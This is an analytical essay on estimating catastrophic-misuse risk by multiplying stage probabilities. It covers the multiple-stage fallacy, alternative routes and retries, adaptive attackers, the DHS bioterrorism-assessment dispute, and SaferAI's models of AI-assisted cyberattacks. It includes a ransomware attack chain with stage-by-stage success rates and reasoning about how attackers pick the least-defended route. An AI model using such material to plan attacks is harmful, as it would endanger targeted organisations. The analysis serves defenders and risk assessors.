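1. Forecasters multiply unconditional probabilities, when each should assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded.
2. Forecasters who know this still adjust too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds less than watching him do it.
3. They treat stages as required when there are ways around them. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage never took place.
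4. People prefer moderate probabilities, so adding stages drives the product towards zero.
5. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages.

Small errors at each stage can compound into a large error in the final estimate. Six stages at 50% multiply to 1.6%, and six at 70% multiply to 12%. Silver later settled on something close to the second figure. He considered 2% or 5% too low, but in a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) he wrote that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Fortune (2016) reports that he was giving Trump a 12% or 13% chance in early January. In Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he attributed the problem to the early forecasts not having come from a statistical model.

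This case is weak evidence against staged estimates in general. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Arbital accepts that a low initial figure may have been reasonable. The gap between 25% and 75% after four stages is stronger evidence. It suggests that Silver did not properly condition his later probabilities on the earlier stages, which is a mistake in the inputs rather than in multiplying them.

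In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) replied to Yudkowsky, who had used jefftk's estimate of the odds of cronics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) as an egregious example of the fallacy. Jefftk wrote that his probabilities were conditional, as he had stated in a footnote, and that he saw no alternative route likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had little motive to be sceptical. But he agreed that it is very hard to take full account of a series of imagined surprises, and counted this as a reason to take staged predictions less seriously.

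In support of staged estimates, he argues that businesses routinely break the path from visitor to customer into steps, estimate each one, and do much better than by guessing the overall rate, but he gives no figures. The comparison also favours staged models more than it should, because a business can count how many people who reached each step went on to the next, while nobody can do this for most stages of a catastrophic attack.

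In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) apply the method to a forecast about AI progress. They argue that getting above 10% would take stage probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". Yudkowsky's complaint is about relying on this feeling. In Trump's case, the market price in March corresponded to roughly 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other, which might have sounded overconfident without a market to check against. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a better answer on conditioning. When a reader objected that cheaper AI and mass production of chips go together, they replied that their 46% for chip production was already conditional, and that an unconditional figure would be much lower.

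There are psychological reasons to expect errors in both directions. People reportedly fail to multiply probabilities when they judge a chain of independent events. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain this, since outside of puzzles, success at several stages is usually a reason to expect success at the next. Someone who judges an attack as a whole may therefore overestimate its probability, and writing out the stages would correct that.

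Splitting an event into alternative ways it could happen, rather than into required stages, tends to raise the total probability people assign to it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built their 1994 support theory around this effect. Jefftk gives the example of a person who assigns 50% to war, but also 50% each to war with Russia and war with China. Unless the two wars always occur together, the separate estimates imply a probability of war above 50%. None of this evidence comes from experts judging the stages of an attack, so it can't provide a correction factor.

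The preference for moderate probabilities could bias a misuse model's estimate in either direction. It makes the product too low when the true conditional probabilities are close to 1, as they may have been for a candidate who had already won four stages, and too high when a stage is nearly impossible. An expert who says 5% for a stage whose true probability is 0.05% inflates the estimated risk a hundredfold. The forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial overestimated completion both with and without AI, though that is only one trial. The preference also makes hard and easy stages look more alike than they are, so a ranking by lowest probability will understate how much harder the hardest stage is than the others.

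## Alternative routes, repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

A chain model assumes that each stage has only one route through it and that the attacker tries it once. Arbital attributes some underestimates to stages that turned out to be avoidable. Attackers can also retry a stage after failing. Another route or enough retries can make the hardest stage one of the easier ones.

### Several routes through one stage

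When any one of several routes is enough, the stage fails only if every route fails. Engineers call this an OR gate. If the routes succeed independently, with probabilities r₁, r₂ and so on, then:

**Stage probability = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₘ)**

Suppose the building stage of the invented example chain has two routes, with success probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04. An attacker who tries both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.088. If defenders close the better route, the stage still has a success probability of 0.04, so the risk falls by only 55%, rather than to zero as it would if the stage had a single route.

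Anterola and colleagues use this OR formula for the start of a cyberattack, where an intruder might get in by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw. The simulated network they use to estimate capability has a fixed entry route so that results are comparable. The formula therefore applies to their general threat model, not to the success rates measured on that network.

Alternative routes also give a model's inputs different sensitivities. In a chain model the sensitivities are all equal, which makes them uninformative. Raising the better route's probability by 1% raises the stage's probability by 0.55%, and the same change to the other route raises it by 0.43%. Risk reduction worth is infinite for every stage of a chain, but here it is 2.2 for the better route and 1.76 for the other, so it can help defenders choose which route to close.

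Positive dependence between routes lowers the stage probability, which is the opposite of its effect along a chain. If everyone who could succeed by the second route could also succeed by the first, the second route adds nobody and the stage probability is 0.05.

Routes are also easy to miss. Leaving out a route sets its probability to 0 and so understates the risk, the opposite of the error from leaving out a required stage. Varying the inputs already in the model will not reveal the missing route. Jackson and colleagues note that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, which is harder for AI systems that operate in open-ended settings.

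### Trying again

If an attacker can try a stage n times, and each try succeeds independently with probability p, then:

**Stage probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With p = 0.05 and 20 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Building, which was the hardest stage of the example chain, becomes easier than every stage except planning. Delivery, at 0.1, is now the hardest, and the product for the whole chain rises from 0.0006 to 0.0077.

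Retries also reduce how much AI help on each try raises the stage probability. The laboratory trial's pooled multiplier of 1.42 applies in full to a single try, but over 20 tries the stage probability rises by a factor of only 1.20, because many attackers would have succeeded without the help. AI could matter more by making each try quicker or cheaper, which would allow more tries. Going from one try to 20 multiplies the stage probability by nearly 13.

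An analyst who doesn't know whether attackers get one try or 20 has therefore left out a major uncertainty. Adding it to the range sweep moves the building stage from joint last to second in the ranking, behind delivery and well ahead of acquisition.

The 64% figure is an upper limit unless attackers learn from their failures, because it assumes that every attacker has an independent 5% chance on each try. If instead 5% of attackers have the skill to succeed every time and the rest never succeed, the average success rate is 5% on the first try and still 5% after 20 tries. If half the attackers have a 10% chance on each try and the other half have none, the first-try average is again 5%, but 44% succeed within 20 tries. A measured first-try rate of 5% is therefore compatible with anything from 5% to 64% after 20 tries, and data on first tries can't show which figure is right.

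Time and money limit retries too. If each try takes a month, plotters give up at the rate Righetti assumed, and persistence is unrelated to skill, only about 14% of those who start would succeed within 20 months.

Detection can end the attempts early. If each failed try carries a 5% chance of getting caught, the probability of success within 20 tries falls from 64% to 45%, and a 20% chance lowers it to 21%. The example chain treats avoiding detection as a separate stage with a probability of 0.5. An analyst who adds retries at the building stage without lowering that probability ignores the added risk of getting caught.

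An analyst can also count retries twice. The laboratory trial recorded who finished within eight weeks, so its completion rates already include any retries in that time, and the number of attempts per year, N, may include some retries too. The analyst therefore has to decide whether N counts complete attempts, which repeat every stage, or tries at building, which repeat only that stage.

### Attackers who respond to defences

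Both formulas hold the attacker's plan fixed when the defences change. An attacker who sees that defenders have hardened one stage may switch to another route, target or method. The stage probability then depends partly on how the attacker responds to the defences, so a single fixed number can't represent it.

The two building routes show the difference. Some attackers can afford only one route and pick the one more likely to work.

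| Attacker | No new defence | Better route halved | Better route closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has only the better route | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Tries both routes | 0.088 | 0.064 | 0.04 |
| Picks the better of the two | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the attacker picks the route more likely to succeed, halving that route's chance of success reduces the risk by 20%, and further spending on defending it achieves nothing. A sweep that assumes a single route would predict a 50% reduction, with more to come from further spending.

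In an event tree, the attacker's choice is a chance event, so experts must supply a probability for each option. A decision tree models the choice as a decision, and the computer calculates which option is best for the attacker. The analyst no longer has to supply those probabilities but must specify the attacker's goals and resources, and what the attacker believes about each option.

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 2008 review, describes both kinds of tree and a model with three moves:

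1. The defender invests in protection, and the investments are too large to hide.
2. The attacker observes them and chooses the attack that does the most expected damage.
3. The defender limits the damage with whatever the earlier investments have put in place.

The defender wants the investments that make the attacker's best option as harmless as possible:

**minimise over defences d the maximum over attacks a of [damage(d, a) − best mitigation(d, a)]**

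This requires estimates of the damage from every pairing of defence and attack and of how much each mitigation effort would reduce it, as well as limits on what each side can spend or do. The chapter also describes a game-theoretic model that treats the consequences of each pairing as random. In both approaches, the probability of each attack is an output of the calculation. The chapter calls the three-move model very conservative because the defence is planned against the worst attack available.

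It also recommends red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. This is a comparatively cheap way to find routes that nobody listed, but it does not determine how a defender should divide a budget.

### The Homeland Security assessments

These models came out of a dispute over how the US government ranks biological threats. In April 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess these threats every two years. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, which produced the 2006 assessment using a 17-stage event tree. Parnell, Borio and colleagues explain in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the attackers' choice of target and agent.

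DHS asked the National Research Council to review the assessment. In 2008, the council's committee recommended that nobody use it for decisions until DHS had fixed it. The committee's main objection was that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The event tree relied on judgments about past behaviour, but an attacker looks ahead and adjusts to weak points.

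The committee also asked DHS to simplify the model by merging stages where possible and removing the ones for how often groups start an attack and whether they attack again. It argued that every assumption in the model would change after a first attack, so the same numbers couldn't describe a second attack. It also wanted experts to give a single probability for each event instead of a distribution, which it said would not change the analysis.

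This is correct for expected harm if the inputs are independent, because the mean of a product is then the product of the means. But following this recommendation would have left the model with only averages, and a sensitivity analysis needs ranges to sweep and a spread to divide among the stages.

In a technical reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) defended the distributions on similar grounds, arguing that without them officials would have accepted a ranked list of agents as sound. DHS also denied ignoring the attackers' intelligence. It said that the analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed terrorists' aims and decisions, and that one committee member had agreed in a meeting that such judgments could take these into account.

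DHS's best argument against the alternative, a model in which attackers always choose the most damaging option, was that it assumes attackers know which option that is. The government had spent a decade on consequence models and still couldn't always predict the results of an attack. A realistic decision model would need data on the consequences attackers expect, and DHS had none.

DHS and the committee also disagreed about reporting risks as shares of a total, which DHS had scaled to 100. The committee said this hid the size of the risks. DHS admitted an error in its formula for repeated attacks but said it didn't change the published results, because the affected factor cancelled out in the scaling. By the same logic, a sweep that measured only shares would show no influence from an input that multiplies every agent's risk equally, such as the overall number of attempts, even though doubling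 that input doubles the absolute risk.

Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, also argued, less convincingly, that multiplying many small probabilities makes every threat look small, and that the method would have led analysts to dismiss the attacks of September 11, 2001. But an event tree adds up all its paths, so a low probability for one target doesn't imply a low total. The method underestimates the risk when experts spread the probability too evenly among targets. Suppose an attack on one of ten targets would kill 1,000 people and an attack on any of the others would kill ten. If all ten are equally likely to be attacked, the average is 109 deaths, but an attacker who knows the figures and wants the most deaths will choose the target where 1,000 would die.

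DHS also sought support from outside risk specialists, whom Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt polled for it. The names DHS published included Vicki Bier, John Garrick, Yacov Haimes and Ralph Keeney. DHS concluded from the poll that eliciting probabilities for attackers' decisions was at best reasonable and at worst debatable. The poll is a fair reason to doubt the committee's certainty, but it doesn't show that the 2006 numbers were good. In its public response to the final report, DHS promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable".

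### Brown and Cox against Ezell

In 2010 Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three co-authors defended probabilistic methods in *Risk Analysis*. One of the co-authors, Steve Bennett, had managed the assessment. The five called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk and argued that judging an attacker's behaviour from current knowledge is not fundamentally different from judging a natural hazard.

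In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied with counterexamples to a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and its consequences. This is essentially the expected-harm formula. Gerald Brown had served on the committee and helped to develop the three-move model, so both sides had their own methods to defend.

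One counterexample is a published ranking that changes the attacker's choice. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker reads the list. The attacker expects strong defences against the attacks at the top and poor odds of success with those at the bottom, so chooses the one in the middle. Publishing the ranking has then made it wrong. If the attacker instead copies whatever the experts put first, that prediction comes true even if the ranking was random.

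Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do research of their own. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. An undefended success kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. The best defence depends on what the attacker can find out before choosing. These are the expected deaths under Brown and Cox's assumptions:

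| What the attacker can find out | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who assumes that the attacker will choose the option more likely to succeed puts everything into defending against B. Robust optimisation, which Brown and Cox recommend, means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here is the light defence against both.

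They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both options, because the attacker will sometimes find that neither would work and give up. This is wrong by their own numbers if risk means expected deaths. Research reduces the number of attacks but raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%.

The example is strong evidence against leaving the attacker's information out of a model, but weaker evidence against using probability. Ordinary conditional probabilities produce every figure in the table once the defender knows what research is possible. If the defender is unsure only whether the attacker can test B, the heavy defence leads to fewer expected deaths whenever there is more than a 37.5% chance that the attacker can't. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but they object that analysts can use the formula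 without doing so.

Timing raises a similar problem. Suppose one site's chance of suffering a successful attack is 20% on half of all days and 80% on the rest, while another site's is always 60%. The first site looks safer because its average is 50%, but an attacker who waits for a high-risk day succeeds there 80% of the time. More generally, the factors in the formula are correlated, and ignoring the correlation can reverse a ranking. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) traces this point to an article Cox published in 2008.

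Pooled records can also make the less effective attack look more effective. Brown and Cox invent a history in which attack A succeeded 46% of the time and attack B 11%. Yet elite attackers did better with B (91% against 50%), and so did ordinary attackers (10% against 5%). A looked easier only because elite attackers used it in 1,000 of their 1,011 attacks. If a new defence against A pushed everyone to B, and these rates held, overall success would rise from 29% to 49%. But the elite attackers' preference for A would be odd if they knew that B worked better. Perhaps B is expensive or opportunities to use it are rare, in which case many of them could not switch.

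Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot consider facts they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. A counterexample shows that the formula can mislead, but not how often, and calling something a first-order indicator already allows for some errors.

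They were more persuasive about track records. Ezell had cited a crisis-forecasting programme with a standard of 80% accuracy. An evaluation of the programme found that a naive model relying on past outcomes could come close to that standard and still miss every new conflict. Accuracy would be similarly misleading for catastrophic misuse, because a forecast of "no attack" would have been right almost every year.

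### What adaptation does to a sweep

An ordinary sweep varies the other inputs but holds the attacker's choices fixed, which can cause error in either direction. Suppose experts say that 70% of attackers will choose the better of the two building routes, with a 5% chance of success, and 30% will choose the other, with a 4% chance. The stage probability is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.047. If a defence cuts the better route's chance to 0.01 and the shares stay fixed, the stage probability falls 60%, to 0.019. But attackers who switch freely would see their chance of success fall only 20%, from 5% to 4%.

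Now suppose AI raises the neglected route's success probability from 0.04 to 0.2. With fixed shares, the stage probability roughly doubles, to 0.095, but if all attackers switch to the improved route, it quadruples, from 0.05 to 0.2. A sweep with fixed choices can therefore overrate a safeguard and underrate AI uplift in the same model. Recalculating the attacker's choice for every set of input values corrects both errors.

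A model with a perfectly informed attacker can make a rejected route look unimportant, because a route affects the output only when it is the best one. A small sweep around the central values would give the 0.04 route a sensitivity of zero, even though a modest improvement would make it the only route that affects the output. The analyst needs to sweep far enough to include the point where the attacker switches routes.

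DHS's objection suggests a middle case, in which attackers prefer better options but make mistakes. In one simple version, the share of attackers who choose a route is proportional to its success probability raised to a power. With a power of 0 they choose at random, and with a very high power they almost always choose the best route. If a defence cuts the better route's success probability from 0.05 to 0.01 and the other route's stays at 0.04, the risk falls by 44% with a power of 0, 25% with a power of 1 and 20% with perfect choice.

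Nobody has measured this power for real attackers, and it may change as AI improves. DHS argued in 2008 that terrorists lacked the means to compare complex plans. An AI system that could compare plans for them would move them closer to perfect choice, where hardening a single route achieves least.

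## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks as a full application

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a set of nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that covers every step described so far, from choosing the attacks to ranking what drives the risk. The models follow the general method of Murray and colleagues, which is meant to convert an AI system's test score into an estimate of annual damage with a stated level of confidence. Cyberattacks suit this method better than biological attacks because they happen constantly and leave some records. Most of the inputs are still judgments, and for eight of the nine models a language model supplied the judgments about AI.

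### Choosing attacks and dividing them into stages

The researchers defined each scenario by its attacker, target and method. Attackers range from a lone amateur to the top-priority cyber unit of a leading state. The scenarios include invoice fraud, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large power utilities, and espionage against a weapons contractor. The researchers favoured attacks with a long history and dropped any in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. This was a sensible use of limited time, but given this selection, it is unsurprising that AI raises the risk in most of the nine models.

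Each model uses the expected-harm formula with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the success probability and the damage per success in dollars. The researchers took the stages that make up the success probability from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics". A tactic became a stage only if failing at it would end the attack.

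In some models, preparation has a success probability of 100% because an attacker who fails to prepare never launches the attack. Such failures lower the number of attempts instead. AI might still improve the preparation, but these models count that improvement in later stages. AI may therefore help a great deal at a stage that has no share of the uplift.

Experts estimated each stage assuming the attacker had succeeded at the one before. This is enough if attackers must pass every earlier stage to reach the next. But the researchers note that real attackers use the tactics in varying order and sometimes repeat them. In that case, success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at all the earlier ones.

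The baseline numbers come from crime statistics, security companies' reports and the researchers' own arithmetic. To estimate how many groups carry out one kind of ransomware attack on small companies, the researchers started with about 700 groups that work with ransomware gangs. They assumed that about 200 have the right size and skill, that 40% of those target companies of this size, that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of those break in by the method in the scenario, which leaves about ten groups. Sources disagreed widely about the share that both encrypt and steal data, so the researchers chose 40% as the most directly usable figure.

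The low estimate of one group and the high estimate of 40 come from lowering or raising three of these shares together. The researchers entered these estimates as the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the shares vary independently and each low value is already unlikely, all three would be that low together much less than 5% of the time. The range may therefore be too wide for those percentiles, which would inflate this factor's contribution to the uncertainty.

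The baselines for six stages of the same risk model appear in the language model's reasons for its estimates. The last column gives each stage's share of the attack's total difficulty, measured as −ln p.

| Stage | Baseline | Largest possible multiplier | Share of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 1.67 | 15% |
| Run hostile code | 50% | 2 | 20% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 1.43 | 10% |
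| Spread to other machines | 65% | 1.54 | 13% |
| Encrypt the victim's data | 80% | 1.25 | 7% |
| Get the victim to pay | 30% | 3.33 | 35% |

The product of these six probabilities is about 3.3%, so AI could raise it by at most a factor of about 30. The number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage have no such ceiling.

### From test scores to stage probabilities

The researchers looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two that AI systems had not yet mastered. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The models represent an AI system's capability by the hardest task it can solve, on the assumption that it can also solve every easier one.

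Real AI systems don't solve every task up to some level of difficulty and fail every harder one. The best agent on BountyBench solved five detection tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. They added the ranks to get 113, then found the longest sum 1 + 2 + 3 + … that didn't exceed it. That sum ends at 14 and totals 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. An attacker whose AI system solves two easy tasks and three much harder ones may be in quite a different position from one whose system solves the 14 easiest.

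The human experts judged fewer tasks than the language model did, so the researchers had to set the level separately for each group. On Cybench, the level for the human experts is a task that the fastest human team solved in 11 minutes, while the level for the language model is a task that took the fastest team 43 minutes. On BountyBench, the researchers rank the human experts' task 13th in their text but 16th in their table, which would put it above the cut-off.

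These settings define the study's "state of the art" level, as of October 2025. At that time Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks it attempted, and an OpenAI agent had scored 12.5% on BountyBench. The BountyBench score was already old, because nobody had added newer systems to the leaderboard. A second level, "saturated", describes a hypothetical AI system that has mastered both benchmarks. After a year of newer models, the saturated level may be the better guide to what attackers can use now.

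Neither benchmark tests persuasion, although the ransomware attack makes money only if the victim is persuaded to pay. The experts disagreed about this stage more than about most others, partly because they couldn't tell whether an AI system that is good at coding would also be good at negotiating.

### Nine experts and five personas

The researchers used the IDEA protocol only for the model of ransomware against small companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. In each round, every expert gave 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five capability levels, with a range and a written reason for each estimate. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

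The researchers didn't ask about inputs with a baseline probability of 85% or more, to limit the number of questions. AI can multiply the probability of such a stage by at most 1.18, so skipping one loses little. But raising three such stages from 85% to 100% could multiply the overall risk by 1.6, and the models attribute no uplift to a skipped stage, even if AI helps with it.

For the other eight models, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. It gave only one round of estimates because a second had not improved them much in early tests. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

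The researchers fitted a distribution to each estimate. They used the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, for probabilities and the related PERT distribution for quantities. PERT has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6.

### Shapley values on a product

The researchers used Shapley values to find which factors drive the uplift. A factor's Shapley value here is its average effect on the risk over every order in which the factors can be switched from their baseline to their AI-assisted values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline risk is $100 million a year, and that AI doubles the number of attackers and raises the success probability by half. Switching the number of attackers first adds $100 million, and the success probability then adds another $100 million. In the other order, the success probability adds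 $50 million and the number of attackers adds $150 million. On average, the number of attackers accounts for $125 million of the $200 million increase, or 62.5%.

The researchers took the logarithm of the risk before doing this, so switching factor i from its baseline mean Bᵢ to its AI-assisted mean Uᵢ adds the same amount in every order:

**ln(Uᵢ × the other factors) − ln(Bᵢ × the other factors) = ln(Uᵢ / Bᵢ)**

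Because the numbers being averaged are identical, the Shapley value is ln(Uᵢ / Bᵢ), the logarithm of the factor's own multiplier. In the invented case this gives 0.693 for the attackers and 0.405 for the success probability, so the attackers account for 63% of the total. The same calculation divided the AI effects in the earlier example chain, but the ranking can be read directly from a list of the multipliers.

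To compare the nine models, the researchers divided each value by the sum of the absolute values. If AI multiplies the attackers by 2, the attempts by 1.2, the success probability by 1.5 and the damage by 0.9, total risk more than triples, and the shares are 50%, 13%, 29% and −8%. The shares could be exactly the same if every multiplier were so close to 1 that total risk rose by only about 1%. They therefore can't show whether a model's uplift is large enough to worry about.

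The shares may also not match the simulation, because the Shapley calculation multiplies the mean of each factor, whereas the simulation draws all the factors in a run from one expert. If one expert gives two stages 0.1 each and another gives them 0.5 each, the means multiply to 0.09, but the average of the two experts' products is 0.13.

### What drove the estimated risk

AI as of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase for invoice fraud by amateurs. It lowered the estimate in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware against large companies.

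None of the four factors was the main driver of uplift in every model. The largest contributor in one model could have a negligible or negative effect in another. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The language model's explanation was that more attempts would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure than a group has.

Five tactics mattered most within the success probability: getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights, spreading, and "impact", which in ransomware means encrypting the data. Their order also changed from model to model. Getting in was among the most important tactics in many models but had a negative share in others.

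The model with human estimates has a clearer pattern. With AI at its October 2025 level, gaining administrator rights accounted for most of the increase in the success probability, while spreading to other machines contributed little. With a saturated AI system, the contributions were more even. The researchers also ranked the stages by difficulty, using −ln p as in the table above. Gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading without AI, but spreading was the bigger obstacle with the AI of October 2025. A defender would therefore look at gaining administrator rights to see where AI has helped attackers most, and at spreading to see where attackers now fail more often.

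The baselines in the table don't reproduce this order. At 70% and 65%, spreading is already slightly harder than gaining administrator rights. The researchers may have used the averages of fitted distributions instead of the central values. When two stages are this close, that choice can change which one counts as the bottleneck.

To measure uncertainty rather than uplift, the researchers calculated Borgonovo's delta, the index that compares whole distributions. They report that knowing any single factor would not fully explain the distribution of the total risk, and conclude that all four factors contribute similarly. That conclusion holds only if the four index values are close to one another. The observation doesn't show this, because one factor could matter three times as much as each of the others and still leave much of the distribution unexplained. The calculation also treats the success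 probability as one factor, so it doesn't rank the stages by uncertainty.

### How the estimators shape the ranking

The researchers could compare the language model's estimates with those of human experts on one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. The experts' estimate of total uplift was much larger, in places more than ten times the language model's. Two low estimates are enough to produce such a gap, since multiplying two quantities that are each 70% lower reduces the product by a factor of 11.

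If the language model had underestimated every factor by the same proportion, the total would be wrong but the ranking of factors might still be right. Underestimating only the quantities lowers the shares attributed to attackers, attempts and damage and raises the share attributed to the success probability. Suppose AI actually triples the attempts and doubles the success probability. An estimate of attempts that is 40% too low gives a multiplier of 1.8, which puts the success probability first. An estimate that is 70% too low gives a multiplier of 0.9 and a negative share for attempts. The finding that attempts per attacker never came first is therefore weak, because it relies largely on an estimator that tends to underestimate this kind of input.

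Some of the negative shares have other causes. In several risk models, the language model's rationale was that AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker, which would lower the risk slightly. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the mean even when the most likely value is unchanged. For example, if the number of ransomware groups has limits of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the PERT mean is 13.5. If an estimator thinks AI changes nothing and answers 10 again, but with a range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10, which appears as a 26% drop in the number of attackers. In the espionage model, all four factors fell at the October 2025 level. Ranking factors by their most likely values would avoid this problem, but calculating expected harm requires means.

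Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware elicitation with two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also worked on the original study, so this isn't a fully independent check. Both models' estimates again tracked the human medians well for probabilities but diverged from them for counts. This time the count estimates weren't always below the experts'. For the more capable AI systems, Opus 4.1 estimated more uplift in the number of attackers and attempts than the experts did. Which factor ranks first could therefore depend on which company's model the analyst uses.

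Lorenz and Fritz also traced one disagreement to the briefing, which listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. When they asked about the size of the ransom, four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these two numbers, $165,000. This counts the chance of payment twice, because payment is already a stage in the model. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every capability level, while Opus 4.1 started close to the median but rose to 1.7 times the median at the highest level.

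The mistaken starting point is exactly 70% below the correct one, and 70% is also the largest gap the original researchers found between people and their language model. This may be a coincidence, since they used a different model and don't say which quantity had the largest gap. If it isn't, part of the apparent caution comes from a badly worded question. One of the human experts also gave an answer that was a third of the baseline, and may have misread the same line.

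Using five personas does little to correct an error they all share. Lorenz and Fritz found that in the first round, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the panels saw a summary of each other's answers, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between language models shrank only to 4.4. An analyst would therefore learn more about the uncertainty in these estimates by adding a second company's model than by adding a sixth persona.

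Lorenz and Fritz also tested five language models on questions with known answers, asking them to predict a given AI agent's score on a security benchmark. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell sharply when the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, so the predictions relied on prior information about the agents. But predicting one test score from others is much easier than predicting what a criminal group will do. Across the benchmarks, the models' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. Delta depends on the ranges, so similar overconfidence in them would affect it too.

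The human estimates are not a firm standard either. People who know the answer should give narrow ranges near the group's average, and outliers should give wide ones. Among the nine experts, the correlation between range width and distance from the average ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. In an earlier study of how AI might help attackers write malware, two panels of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. When Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to GPT-5.1, it differed from the first panel by only 5 points.

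### Why publish the numbers at all

The SaferAI researchers call their results illustrative and warn against using them directly for decisions without further validation. They consider the results useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. Relative comparisons are more reliable than absolute estimates when the errors are similar, because a shared error cancels out. In these models the errors differ between probabilities and quantities, so a ranking of the four factors may be no more reliable than the dollar figures. A ranking of stages within one attack is better supported, since the language model's probability estimates were close to the experts', though this could be checked for only one of the nine scenarios.

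Murray and colleagues argue for publishing because explicit numbers let critics say exactly which input they dispute. They add that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of ten times as much can be compared with what happens. They also cite the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Critics attacked its probabilities, and the US regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979, but it had identified seemingly minor failures as the main contributors to accident risk. The accident at Three Mile Island later that year began with failures of this kind. This example suggests that a model can be useful before its totals are accurate, though we can't infer from one success how often an early model's ranking turns out to be right.

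A commenter on the researchers' online summary asked whether it would be more accurate to describe an AI system to the experts and ask them for the annual damage. The researchers repeated that narrow questions are easier and added that experts agree on them more readily. They cited studies from 1988 to 1996 that support splitting up a question, but admitted that these are old and may not apply. Their main defence was the Shapley analysis, which shows how much of the total comes from each factor. An expert who gives only a total can't show this, and the researchers wanted to know where the risk comes from as well as how large it is.

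The commenter thought that easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every stage but not on the total, the commenter argued, they must disagree about the structure of the model, and the analyst has hidden that disagreement by choosing the structure on their own. The researchers answered that people asked for a total may be imagining different attacks, so they may not be disagreeing about the risk. The researchers hope to collect estimates of both the stages and the total, and to use the totals to find where the staged model is unrealistic, but they haven't yet had the time or money.

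The commenter also objects that the models ignore how profitable attacks attract more attackers and how heavy losses make defenders spend more. This omission affects the attribution. Suppose AI's only direct effect is to double the chance that an attack succeeds, and criminals respond by making twice as many attempts. The risk quadruples. The Shapley calculation attributes half of the increase to the success probability and half to the number of attempts, even though the attempts increased only because success became more likely.

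## Rankings when the ranges are themselves guesses

The rankings by uncertainty so far have taken each stage's range as given, but for most stages the width of that range is someone's guess about how wrong they might be.

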